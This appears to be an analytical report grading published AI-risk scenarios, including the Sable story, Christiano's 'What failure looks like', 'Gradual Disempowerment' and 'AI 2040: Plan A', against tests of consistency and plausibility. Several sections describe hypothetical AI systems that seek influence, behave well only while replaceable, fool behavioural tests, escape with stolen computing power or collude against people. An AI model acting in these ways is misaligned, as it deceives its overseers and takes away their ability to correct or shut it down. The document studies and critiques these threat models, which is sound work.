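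In *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, they compare this to chess. Nobody weaker than the chess program Stockfish can predict its moves, but anyone can predict that it will beat them. Yudkowsky made the same argument earlier in *Belief in Intelligence*, with the chess champion Garry Kasparov as one example. Yudkowsky's other example is a friend driving him to an airport in an unfamiliar city, where he can't predict the turns but can predict that they will arrive.

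These examples show that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it, but not that an AI takeover is such an outcome. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky says he can predict the result of Kasparov's game because he knows what Kasparov wants. Nobody knows what a misaligned superintelligence would want, and the book stresses how strange its goals would be. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need another premise, that taking control would help with almost any goal. They support it by arguing that an AI that controls the world's resources, and that nobody can switch off, can get more of whatever it wants.

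Chess also gives both players the same pieces. A decent club player with a full set would beat a Stockfish that had only a king and one pawn. An AI that starts with stolen computing time and no factories may be in a similar position, at least at first. Kraus argues more generally that intelligence is not the same as power, and that people could have billions of other capable AI agents on their side. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that those agents might cooperate with one another and exclude people. That again depends on how well people can align the agents, and Kraus argues that even imperfect alignment might prevent widespread collusion.

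Even if every path makes a takeover possible, the chance can differ a lot from one to another. Here are invented figures for the three openings:

| Opening | Chance of this opening | Chance of takeover if all paths converge | Chance of takeover if slow progress helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A breakthrough soon | 30% | 95% | 90% |
| A stall, then a breakthrough | 30% | 95% | 70% |
| Gradual improvement | 40% | 95% | 30% |
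| Overall | | 95% | 60% |

Multiplying each opening's chance by the chance that it leads to takeover, then adding the results, gives an overall chance of takeover of 95% in one case and 60% in the other. Either would justify alarm, but only the first is close to the certainty in the book's title. Adding more stories wouldn't show which column is right if they all assumed that alignment fails.

Collier argues that if AI improves continuously, developers get more than one attempt at alignment. *Contra Collier on IABIED* replies that they can practice on weaker systems but still get only one attempt at the first AI able to take over, just as people who had already built many spacecraft might have only one chance to deflect an asteroid. This is true by definition, since a second attempt would come too late, but it doesn't show how much the practice helps. Yudkowsky and Soares expect methods that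 work on safe AIs to fail on dangerous ones, but Kraus finds that they don't explain why the break between the two should be so sharp.

The two stories also end differently, since U3 keeps some people alive. Both endings fit the prediction that people lose control, but only one fits the prediction that everyone dies. People who argue for convergence on extinction therefore have to explain why an AI that had already won would have no reason to spare anyone.

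In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu complain that the book relies on parables and the Sable story instead of evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that the story isn't the evidence, and write in *Why did you pick this setup?* that the arguments in the first part "are what ultimately carry the case". They invite unconvinced readers to write an equally detailed story in which things go well, and say that such stories tend to make AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically weak. The exercise can help find hidden assumptions, but it can't show which outcome is more likely, because a detailed happy story would be as improbable as a detailed disaster.

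### The verdicts

The grades for Clymer's story are based on the outline of its plot and are provisional, especially the traceability grade. The grades for Sable cover only the story itself, and the last column lists what Yudkowsky and Soares supply elsewhere.

| Test | Clymer's story | Sable story | What the rest of the book and its website add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Partly met: competition explains the ignored warnings, but not why every later search for sabotage fails | Partly met: the escape has causes, but the world's failure to suspect an AI for years does not | A reason to expect at least one careless company |
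| Driving uncertainties | Not met: the plot gives one answer each on alignment, speed and human response | Partly met: it mentions other choices people could make, but treats the failure of alignment as settled | Other openings, and an account of how a more cautious company could avoid the disaster |
| Challenge | Readers who expected AI to transform the world soon: partly met. Others: partly met. The route is concrete, but the plot gives thin reasons for its pace | Readers who expected AI to transform the world soon: partly met, because safeguards that worked on weaker models fail. Others: partly met, because the story shows a danger without proving it | The argument about goals, which raises the grade for other readers to met |
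| Traceability | Partly met: each stage leads to the next, but the plot doesn't establish the two-year timetable | Not met: readers have to accept Sable's abilities and goals as given | Reasons for the goals and a frank account of the plot choices, which raise the grade to partly met |
| Differentiation | Not met: there is one story | Not met: the branches it mentions all end the same way | More openings, but no different ending |

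## Slow loss of control in What Failure Looks Like and Gradual Disempowerment

In the stories about U3 and Sable, one AI system defeats humanity. Two other well-known texts describe people losing control slowly, without any single AI causing it. *What failure looks like* (2019), by AI researcher Paul Christiano, is about a world where developers have failed to make AI that tries to do what people want. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if each AI does what its developers ask.

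### Measurable goals and influence-seeking systems

The first part of Christiano's post is about goals that are easy to measure. A police force can try many ways of reducing the number of reported crimes and see within weeks which ones work. Finding out which ones prevent crime takes longer and requires some understanding of why people commit it. Machine learning widens this gap between easy and hard-to-measure goals, because it can search through far more strategies for anything measurable. In the end, the police suppress complaints, companies manipulate their customers, and advisers mislead investors about their investments.

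For a while people notice and choose better measures. Then the job becomes too complex for them, so they hand it to AI, which pursues another measurable goal. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Many people are still getting richer, so experts can't agree on whether anything is wrong.

The second part of What Failure Looks Like is about AI systems that seek influence. Training tries out a huge number of behaviours and keeps the ones that score well. A system that seeks influence will score well too, because people will give it more responsibility if it does good work. Tests for good behaviour won't remove it if it can work out what the testers want to see. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce such systems.

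The influence-seekers behave well as long as people can replace them. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster makes so many automated systems fail at once that people can't recover, and the influence-seekers no longer have a reason to cooperate. Christiano also describes a quieter version, in which military leaders give an order one day and find that nothing happens.

### How people could lose their leverage

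*Gradual Disempowerment* starts from the idea that the economy, culture and governments serve people partly because they need people. People steer these systems deliberately as voters and consumers, but also without trying, by doing the work these systems depend on.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and workers have received about 60% of GDP for over a century. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI works better and more cheaply than people, companies that keep people in charge will lose to companies that don't, and most wages will disappear. People might still live comfortably on investments or government payments while a growing share of the economy serves the AI systems' own operations. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run industries outbid people for land and energy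 until many can't afford necessities.

Ideas have also depended on people to spread. An ideology that killed all its followers would die with them, but it could survive if AI systems repeated it to each other. Kulveit and colleagues cite Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations online, the posts ended up in training data, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. Sydney is a mild example of culture that no longer depends on people, because it did little harm and people spread it for entertainment.

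Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, which limits what a ruler can do to the population. A government that is funded by taxes from AI companies and automates its police has much less reason to fear that people will refuse to cooperate.

Each of the three systems could protect people from the other two, but using one to repair another can weaken the first. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. Nobody would starve, but people would depend for money on a government that no longer needs their taxes. Companies that profit from automation can also spend some of the profits on lobbying and advertising to speed it up.

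The comparison with countries that live on oil money supports part of this argument. Kulveit and colleagues use it to argue that rulers become less responsive to citizens when they don't need their taxes. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) overstates this by claiming that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can apparently survive oil wealth.

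"Gradual Disempowerment" recommends taxing AI before governments lose their reasons to look after citizens. This shows that the mechanism can inform a decision even without a narrative. The tax raises the same problem as a government that pays everyone an income, because it would make the state more dependent on AI companies for revenue.

### Are these scenarios?

Spaniol and Rowland turned their six-part definition into a series of questions, and a text has to pass each one to reach the next.

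| Question | *What failure looks like* | *Gradual Disempowerment* |
|---|---|---|
| Is it about the future? | Yes | Yes |
| Is it about outside forces? | Yes | Yes |
| Is it a narrative? | Just about: events follow one another, but without dates or named actors | Mostly not: it is an argument with sketches of where things might end |
| Is it plausible? | Yes | Yes, though critics dispute the ending |
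| Does it belong to a systematic set? | No | No |
| Does it differ meaningfully from the others in the set? | Its two parts differ, but one can lead to the other | Its versions differ in degree |

Christiano's post fails at the fifth question, as Clymer's single story does, so it is a scenario in the same loose sense. The forum LessWrong files it under "Short AGI scenarios". *Gradual Disempowerment* fails at the third question. According to *The Current state of scenario development* (2007), some people call any description of an alternative future a scenario, while a narrower definition includes only stories. The paper meets only the broader definition, and is more like a theory that somebody could use to write scenarios.

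Leaving out the story has advantages. Christiano writes that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be very unlikely. His account would still apply if the leading company, country or decade were different, whereas a wrong guess about Chinese industrial policy counts against *AI 2027*. Because his account doesn't depend on a series of specific events, a reader also can't multiply their probabilities to show that it is improbable.

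The disadvantage is that readers have little to check. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise at first and collapse later, before automation is complete. Rising wages would therefore fit both their account and a future in which AI is good for workers. They propose better measures, such as AI's share of GDP, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. But they leave the critical thresholds to future research, so nobody can yet say which values would be alarming.

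Leaving out dates also makes it easy to miss gaps in the timing. Suppose wages collapse in 2035 but the police and the army still rely on people until 2050. For 15 years, officers could still refuse to act against angry voters. If the police were automated first, there would be no such period. Gradual Disempowerment doesn't have to specify the order of these events, as a dated scenario would. The clearest dates in the paper come from a quotation by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who estimated a 50% chance that people will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, with 40 of those percentage points falling between 2030 and 2040.

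*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) fills in the steps with a flowchart that goes from capable AI to widespread use, then to lost jobs and people who can't afford to survive. This is easier to follow, but it concentrates on the economy, and a government could interrupt this sequence by paying people an income. The flowchart leaves out the original argument about why such payments might not be enough.

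### Why wouldn't people correct course?

People in these futures still have votes, property and laws, so the scenarios need to explain why people don't use them to keep control. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents, argues against the worry about disempowerment that people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that elections could continue while politicians rely on AI to write, explain and carry out the laws.

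That would be a serious loss, but not necessarily a permanent one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that disempowerment is permanent only if people lose both their influence and every realistic way of getting it back. Depending on AI, or delegating decisions to it for a time, is not enough. Automated security forces are the most plausible cause of permanent loss, because they could stop a protest movement before it grew. But somebody has to command those forces, which suggests a dictatorship more than a world with nobody in charge.

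Tom Davidson made a similar objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). If AI does all the work and earns no wages, all income goes to the people who own capital. If AI earns wages, competition between easily copied systems might push them down to the cost of computing, or governments could tax them. Davidson expects this to leave a few people extremely rich and powerful, but he sees no reason for those few to lose control as well. He guesses that all of humanity losing power despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

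An example with invented numbers shows what the disagreement about property depends on. Suppose companies that no person really controls hold 1% of the world's wealth and grow by 10% a year. People hold the other 99%, spend part of their returns, and grow their wealth by 5% a year. The two sides are equal after *n* years, when:

99 × 1.05ⁿ = 1 × 1.10ⁿ, so *n* = ln 99 ÷ ln(1.10 ÷ 1.05) ≈ 99

By then people are about 120 times richer than at the start but own only half of the world's wealth. This is relative disempowerment, and it could feel like prosperity throughout. But if the uncontrolled companies start with no wealth, they never gain any. Davidson sees no competitive reason for people to give AI that first 1%, because an owner can let AI run a company without supervision and still keep the profits.

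Jan Kulveit replied beneath the post that owning something on paper is different from controlling it. He gave the example of English kings, who once set customs duties and spent the money. The tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but he has almost no say over it. Another reader objected that kings didn't lose this power quietly, pointing out that Parliament's side executed Charles I and that James II lost his throne. The example therefore shows that rulers can keep formal authority after losing real control, but these kings noticed the loss and fought it.

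Kulveit also thinks Davidson overestimates how much the heads of governments and large companies control. They often serve the institution more than they direct it, and an AI loyal to the institution would make them easier to ignore. Davidson asked why they wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's goals. Kulveit's reply explains how one leader could lose power, but it explains less well why all of them would.

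Petr Jedlička, in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the feedback in *Gradual Disempowerment* only makes things worse. People who lose their jobs might organise, as the machine-breaking Luddites did in 1811–12 and Hollywood's writers did in 2023, when they demanded rules on AI. Different countries might also take different paths. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but expect the people and countries that resist to lose out to those that don't. The Luddite example supports both sides, because the Luddites noticed the threat early but failed to stop the machines. The possibility of resistance makes a smooth decline less plausible, but it doesn't show that people would win.

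### Could honest AI advisers help?

In Christiano's What Failure Looks Like, trustworthy AI assistants can't prevent the loss of control, because the premise is that developers have failed to build them. Gradual Disempowerment, by Kulveit and colleagues, needs a further reason why such assistants wouldn't prevent it, and lists AI delegates that represent people's interests among its own proposals. Davidson argues that truthful, superintelligent assistants would warn leaders that they were heading for disaster. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, so their leaders could make a deal to avoid it.

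David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Rob Wiblin in a podcast interview that competition would cause a race to the bottom even if everyone's personal AI were perfectly aligned. An honest adviser might tell a chief executive that automating the board is bad for humanity, but that the company will go bankrupt if it refuses. Both statements could be true, so good advice wouldn't remove the conflict between the company's interests and humanity's.

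Advisers could still help the two sides reach an agreement, so the remaining problem is trust. Trying to build the best case against his own view, Davidson imagines that one country's AI can verify another country's AI only by inspecting that AI's code and training data. The second country refuses because the inspector might pass on its secrets. He also imagines about 20 leading AI companies whose customers prefer flattering AI to truthful AI, and people who come to believe that AI deserves to inherit the future. By the end of the scenario, people have given nearly all their influence to AI systems, even though the systems never tried to seize it.

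*Gradual Disempowerment* lacks this concrete story, which a critic wrote instead. Davidson found it more convincing than he had expected, but still thought such large cultural changes were unlikely. He also pointed out that a slow decline gives people time to study the problem, with millions of AI researchers to help them. Christiano's partial answer is that if people fix every small failure promptly, they may never get a warning serious enough to justify an expensive response.

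### Whose expectations do they upset?

Christiano wrote for readers who imagined AI takeover as a surprise attack by a powerful, malicious machine. He gave them a reason to worry about ordinary companies and public services, though he said none of his concerns were new. Kulveit and colleagues challenged the belief that the future will be safe once developers learn to align AI. Their paper confirmed what Zvi Mowshowitz already thought. He welcomed it in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* because he had been trying to make a similar argument for some time.

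Neither text does much to persuade people who doubt that AI will become so capable. But Gradual Disempowerment questions the common assumption that new technology always creates new jobs, arguing that AI could replace human thinking in general, not just particular tasks.

| Test | *What failure looks like* | *Gradual Disempowerment* |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Met: if alignment fails, misleading advisers and rising wealth explain why people don't agree to stop | Partly met: most people's loss of influence has causes, but the loss of control by every leader and owner does not |
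| Driving uncertainties | Met: Christiano names alignment, the speed of takeoff and the frequency of influence-seeking, and says how a fast takeoff would change his account | Partly met: it raises open questions about thresholds and remedies, but doesn't explore a future in which people remain economically necessary |
| Challenge | Readers who expected AI to transform the world soon: met, especially if they expected a sudden coup. Others: partly met, because it assumes very capable AI | Readers who expected AI to transform the world soon: met, especially if they thought alignment would be enough. Others: partly met, because it questions their view of automation but not their timelines |
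| Traceability | Partly met: the reasoning and doubts are clear, but there is little evidence | Met: six numbered claims, with sources and open questions, let readers find the step they reject |
| Differentiation | Partly met: the slow decline and the sudden breakdown depend on whether influence-seeking systems spread, but both assume that alignment fails | Not met: relative and absolute disempowerment differ in degree |

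## AI 2040: Plan A, a recommended future

*AI 2027* ended with either human extinction or rule by a few people. In July 2026 its publisher, the AI Futures Project, released *AI 2040*, a story about what should happen instead. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing each other, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 rather than 2030. Thomas Larsen led the work, and his five co-authors include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. They describe it as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", so it is a normative scenario. But they also predict what would happen if governments adopted the plan, and mixing recommendation with prediction has caused much of the argument about the scenario.

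### From an election to a handover

Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026) recounts the scenario year by year. AI dominates the 2028 American election, and in 2029 the president proposes an agreement, which China accepts. Scott Alexander, who wrote part of the scenario, explains China's reasons in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). China's leaders share American worries about social disruption and loss of control, and they are behind in the race, so an enforced tie would suit them.

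In the first year, the owners of large data centres declare their purchases, chip factories declare their sales, and each country sends inspectors to the other. All new training stops. Companies can keep running their existing models, but inspectors install devices that would reveal any new training. Most other countries join by the end of the year.

Research restarts in 2030 under four principles, which Kokotajlo explained in a podcast interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026):

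1. Buy time. Progress slows down whenever regulators aren't confident that the next step is safe.
2. Make research transparent. Companies publish how they train their models, so outsiders can spot unsafe methods or hidden loyalties. Customers' conversations stay private.
3. Spread AI widely. Dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders, so no small group controls the strongest systems.
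4. Keep progress reversible. If the agreement collapses, nobody should be able to race faster than before it began.

Because of the fourth principle, the countries prefer to improve AI with more computing power rather than better algorithms, since a government can switch off a data centre but nobody can take back an algorithm once it has leaked.

By 2035 AI matches the best human experts in every field, and the countries pause again. Billions of AIs research alignment inside guarded data centres, watched by AIs from other companies and countries. In 2040 the regulators trust the results enough to loosen the limits. People hand over so many institutions and machines to AIs that they can no longer shut them all down, and a careful move to superintelligence begins.

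Even with this slowdown, the economy would grow faster than in any boom in history. Real GDP grows by about 50% in 2032, a rate that would double the economy in under two years. Fees on chips and robots pay for a "citizen's dividend" that supports Americans as AI takes over their jobs.

### Checking without trust

Each government can check the other's claims, because training a leading AI model needs huge numbers of chips, which come from a few factories and sit in data centres that are hard to hide. According to Astral Codex Ten, the two countries would take joint control of the supply of new chips, use sales records to find the existing ones, and move them all into data centres that both sides can audit.

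Some chips would still go missing. Within a year, every company with more than 0.001% of the world's computing power must account for it. Hamamoto gives that threshold as about 2,800 "H100-equivalents", a unit based on an Nvidia chip, which implies a world total of 280 million. By the end of the year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1%, or 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Alexander uses a hidden share of 1.5% and reports the team's estimate that a secret project of that size would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion. The plan can therefore tolerate some cheating, but not indefinitely, which is one of the team's reasons for not slowing down further.

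The verification tools may not be ready in time. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the project's own assessment describes core verification work as not started or not on track. Alexander thinks the monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. The plan's use of crude methods in the first year helps, since inspectors can count chips and read sales records before the more advanced devices exist.

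### The alternatives and their odds

The 2029 decision has other possible outcomes, which the scenario covers more briefly. Hamamoto reports the estimates from one of its supplements:

| Plan | What the United States does | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees a verified slowdown with China | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
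| B | Sabotages China's AI projects and uses the extra time for safety | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Slows its own companies through regulation | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C | Leaves the leading company to spend some of its lead on safety | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D | Races at nearly full speed | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

The last column gives the range of estimates from five of the authors. The other estimates are Lifland's and assume that the United States attempts the plan from early 2029. He has little confidence in the exact figures but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. A fifth option, Plan S, would halt progress for at least a few years. Zvi writes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that the authors sympathise with Plan S but think it would be unstable and hard to get support for.

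Friedman also reports the 3–15% range for Plan A. Rodriguez and Cox give 5–20%, but for the broader target of Plan A "or something like it". Low odds weaken a recommendation less than they weaken a forecast, because people can change them. If a campaign moved 10 percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A, the chance of avoiding a takeover would rise, on Lifland's estimates, by 0.10 × (72 − 25) = 4.7 points, a large gain if human survival is at stake.

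The plans that look safest also tend to be the hardest to adopt. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, who also co-wrote *AI 2040*, had already ranked a similar set of plans by the political will each one needs. The best plan needs strong international cooperation for about ten years, while Plan D relies on a small team inside a company that gives it little support.

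### If the agreement fails

Friedman reports a second estimate from the project's analysis, a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. The story depends on the agreement lasting eleven years.

This figure has to fit with Lifland's 72%. Even if every agreement that lasted prevented a takeover, the agreements that failed would have to be followed by a good result about 42% of the time:

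0.52 × 100% + 0.48 × 42% ≈ 72%

In Lifland's table, racing from the start avoids a takeover only 25% of the time. Together, the two estimates imply that a failed agreement is still much safer than no agreement. The comparison is rough, because the estimates come from separate analyses and an impaired agreement might still restrain people. Extra years of safety research could explain the difference. But the researcher Tom Davidson worries about "dry tinder", the stock of chips that would build up during a slowdown. Kokotajlo accepts that if the agreement broke down, countries might race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power.

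The proposed solution is "mutually assured compute destruction". China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, each within easy reach of its rival. If the agreement collapses, both lose the chips they have added. Friedman objects that such exposed targets could tempt a government to strike early, perhaps because of a false alarm. An early strike wouldn't save the attacker's own data centres, so destroying the rival's chips would bring little advantage. Capturing them intact would bring more, and the owner would have to destroy them quickly to prevent it. Both sides would have reasons to act fast in a crisis, which is a serious weakness in a system meant to keep them calm. Canada and Mongolia would also have to volunteer as hosts, and Friedman complains that the scenario treats them as convenient pieces of land.

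### Writing a story to test a policy

In October 2025, while preparing this scenario, the AI Futures Project named its method "scenario scrutiny". People who favour a policy try to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better, checking at each step that no one in it overlooks an obvious way to serve their own interests. The policy probably has a flaw if they can't write such a story, but writing one is only a first test.

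In one worked example, a law makes AI companies pay for the harm they cause, and OpenBrain has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, as it does in *AI 2027*. The threat of a lawsuit might have prevented some risky releases earlier, but OpenBrain would still have to choose between risking losing control of its AI and giving up its lead over China.

A supporter of liability could answer that the law is meant for a different danger, such as criminals misusing AI, which would leave the courts working. The project accepts this answer. The test shows which future a policy suits, so its result depends on the scenario chosen. Someone who finds *AI 2027* far-fetched has no reason to drop liability because it fails in that scenario.

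The method improved Plan A by leading the team to add the crash programme on verification. But the team warns that a writer can become more confident while still glossing over the confusing parts.

### Wise by assumption

Plan A deliberately includes an actor who ignores their own incentives for no apparent reason, which is one of the faults the method should catch. Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that America is wise and far-sighted "by narrative fiat", while its rivals "still have to behave in believable ways". Semafor wrote that the plan reads "a bit like a fairy tale" in which leaders set aside politics and greed. Kokotajlo replied that the aim was careful analysis, not persuasion.

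Plan A is a recommendation, so it has to assume that somebody follows it. It can test whether China would have reasons to sign the agreement, how China might cheat and what inspectors would miss. But it assumes that an American president proposes the agreement, so whether one would has to be studied separately.

The assumption is doubtful because it has to hold past the 2032 and 2036 elections, and a president who signs in 2029 can't bind the winners. Alexander himself cites the nuclear agreement with Iran, which barely lasted two years, as a warning about delay. The United States left that agreement, so the closest precedent counts most against the country whose good judgement the scenario assumes.

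Friedman adds that a frightened president couldn't simply reorganise the industry. Private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls spending, and courts decide property disputes. China could direct its companies more easily, but it would find outside audits and honest disclosure much harder. In his view, the scenario assumes that the United States can direct its companies as China does and that China can be as open to scrutiny as the United States.

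A reader of the launch post for the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* asks why the government wouldn't just take over the AI companies, given how unpopular they are. This is a good question about Plan A, where private companies keep competing. *AI 2040* does consider something close to a government takeover in Plan B, where the president ends up controlling a single project that combines the main American laboratories.

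### Would either side accept the terms?

Friedman's main objection is that the US and China could face the same danger and still disagree about what each should give up. Plan A offers China access to algorithms and time to catch up, the terms Washington would be least likely to accept. Beijing, however, would see an agreement that kept the American lead as containment. Chinese leaders might also understand the risks and still prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI that foreigners can inspect.

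Kokotajlo answers this kind of objection with an example from the Second World War. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other, and Soviet spies were inside the Manhattan Project, yet the two countries' staffs planned the war together. He also argues that an American government has more to fear from its own AI than it had from its own nuclear weapons, because AI might turn on its makers or help a president become a dictator. This gives the United States a reason to give up some of its lead even if China gains. But the wartime allies were already fighting the same enemy, while many politicians doubt that dangerous AI is coming. Friedman's objection therefore stands unless some event convinces both governments of the danger at about the same time.

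Friedman would start with narrower steps, such as crisis hotlines, limited inspections and concessions that either side can withdraw. Greenblatt thinks Plan A would still do good if governments adopted only part of it, so their positions may be closer than they look. In *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) invites competing scenarios and says that nobody has publicly worked through another plan in nearly as much depth. Friedman's gradual approach would be a good candidate for such a scenario, since Friedman too has to explain why small agreements would grow quickly enough to matter.

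### Recommendation or forecast?

Richard Ngo, a part-time consultant to the project, had criticised earlier drafts. The team paid him to write up his remaining objections for the launch and didn't review his critique, "Selective Optimism". In it, he calls *AI 2040* an optimistic forecast and says readers can't tell which events the authors want, which they merely accept and which they dislike but include for realism.

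His main example is the handover. In the story, alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust AI in 2039, and they hand over control in 2040. Ngo thinks ordinary people couldn't understand and consent to such a change so quickly. The authors may agree and think nothing slower is feasible, but the story doesn't make this clear. Ngo also fears that a safety group's fast timetable will make anything slower look politically impossible. He wanted the team to remove every date after the agreement.

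Alexander's launch post supports the complaint. He says the intelligence explosion follows soon after the handover "just for narrative flow", and that if the AIs want until 2100 to be sure it is safe, people should give them that time. The title, however, suggests that the project recommends 2040.

Larsen replied by pointing to a supplement that separates the aspirations from the realistic parts. The main text also marks the difference in places. For example, people outside the United States receive an average dividend of $1,200 in 2032, compared with $45,000 for Americans, and "AI 2040: Plan A" calls the gap "a concession to political reality". According to Zvi, many readers still found it hard to tell the aspirations from the realistic parts. He defends the dates because a story without them would be vague and critics would say so. Similar labels on the other turning points would have answered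 most of Ngo's objection without removing the dates.

Ngo also thinks the scenario underrates domestic politics. He expects American parties and Chinese leaders to worry that AI threatens their power at home well before superintelligence arrives, which could make both countries cautious without a treaty. An agreement that grew out of existing national laws would also be more durable. Kokotajlo has since moved closer to this view. He told Rodriguez that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules, and in August the project published tentative proposals for domestic regulation.

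Ngo's last objection is that the team accepts a fast takeoff too uncritically. He argues that AI has done far better on tests than its effects on the world would suggest, and he sees no explanation of why that gap should close. Kokotajlo replied in the comments that he was generally sympathetic to Ngo's criticisms but "very unsympathetic" to this one. He pointed to years of public forecasts, including some that had underestimated AI's effects, such as AI companies' revenue. He also argued that speeding up AI research is a real-world effect of AI, and probably the most important kind.

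The team has tested its view in public, so it hasn't held that view "uncritically". But those tests don't show how useful Plan A would be if takeoff were slow, when countries would pay for inspections and a pause to prevent something that wasn't about to happen. The assumption could also be wrong in the other direction. By November 2026 the project's forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, two years before the agreement in the story. The authors say that they want something like Plan A soon, and that they chose 2029 because a story needs a date. But a version that began in 2027 would lack the election that leads the president to act, and would leave even less time to build the verification tools.

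### Does one absurd premise spoil the rest?

In *Superintelligence soon*, Pethokoukis (2026) argues that readers can reasonably treat a whole scenario as absurd if a key premise is plainly absurd. He adapts this from a courtroom maxim that a jury may disregard all the testimony of a witness who lied about one thing. He finds the economic argument weak even for readers who accept the technological one.

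The maxim is too broad for Plan A, because inspectors could count chips whether GDP grew by 50% or 5%. Zvi also finds the economic projections too optimistic, but thinks the plan would survive much slower growth. Growth matters for one part of the plan, though. Shared wealth gives voters and other countries a reason to keep to the agreement, and 5% growth would leave much less to share.

Pethokoukis's rule works better against a premise that everything else depends on, most obviously that superintelligence is coming soon and would be enormously powerful. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found the scenario so implausible on this point that he didn't know where to start. Zvi disagrees with him about superintelligence, but accepts that people who don't expect it soon should oppose Plan A.

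### The verdicts

A recommended future also has to be desirable and specify who should do what. Plan A does the second well, assigning specific duties to governments, companies and inspectors. Even its supporters are restrained about how desirable it is. The project calls it the least bad plan it knows of, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments adopt it.

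| Test | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Partly met | China's acceptance and the inspections have causes, but America's good judgement through two more elections does not |
| Driving uncertainties | Partly met | The authors compare several political responses and consider cheating, but don't develop a future with slow takeoff or one in which the agreement comes too late |
| Challenge | Readers who expected AI to transform the world soon: met. Others: partly met | The first group got a detailed case for openness over secrecy and for a slowdown with rapid growth. The second got a new picture of AI policy, but little reason to accept its premise |
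| Traceability | Met | The supplements give assumptions, models and the authors' odds, although the main story doesn't always separate goals from concessions |
| Differentiation | Partly met | The plans lead to a treaty, sabotage, a race or a halt, but all assume that superintelligence is near and alignment is hard |

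## Essays that argue for one expected course

*AI 2040* recommends a future that its writers think unlikely. Three other influential texts argue for a course that their writers expect, or expect as long as the worst risks don't materialise. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, predicts a race between the United States and China that ends in superintelligence by about 2030. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes 50 to 100 years of medical progress happening in 5 to 10. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy gradually, as electricity did.

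All three texts are mainly arguments, with few characters or events, so they are scenarios only in the broad sense that also covers *Gradual Disempowerment*. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that disagreements about AI's effect on society are less about the technology than about how technology develops over time. One of their early examples is the historian Henry Adams, who noticed that coal extraction kept doubling and concluded that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

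### Trend lines and a national race

Aschenbrenner also extends a line, but he explains what drives it and when it should flatten. In his first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he estimates that the computing power used to train leading models grows about 3.2-fold a year, and that better algorithms have an equally large effect. Together they multiply "effective" computing power by ten each year. From the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 to the end of 2027 is four and three-quarter years:

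10^4.75 ≈ 56,000

His own best guess is a factor of roughly 100,000, enough to cut a three-month training run to about a minute. He adds gains from "unhobbling", his term for removing practical handicaps, such as a chatbot's inability to use a computer or work on one task for a week.

A similar increase separated GPT-2, which he compares to a preschooler, from GPT-4, which he compares to a bright high-school student. He argues that another increase of that size could produce a model able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027. This is the least secure step in his argument, because the trend shows only how much computing power and efficiency a model will have. He bases the claim that equal multiples of these produce equal jumps in ability on a comparison with schoolchildren that he calls flawed.

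He also sees "a very real chance" that progress stalls for lack of training data. Companies had already trained models on most of the useful text on the internet, and repeating the same text more than about 16 times adds almost nothing. He expects the companies to find a way round this. But he argues that growth must slow in the early 2030s in any case, because nobody can keep multiplying spending once a single computing cluster costs a trillion dollars, and that AGI may be a long way off if it hasn't arrived by then.

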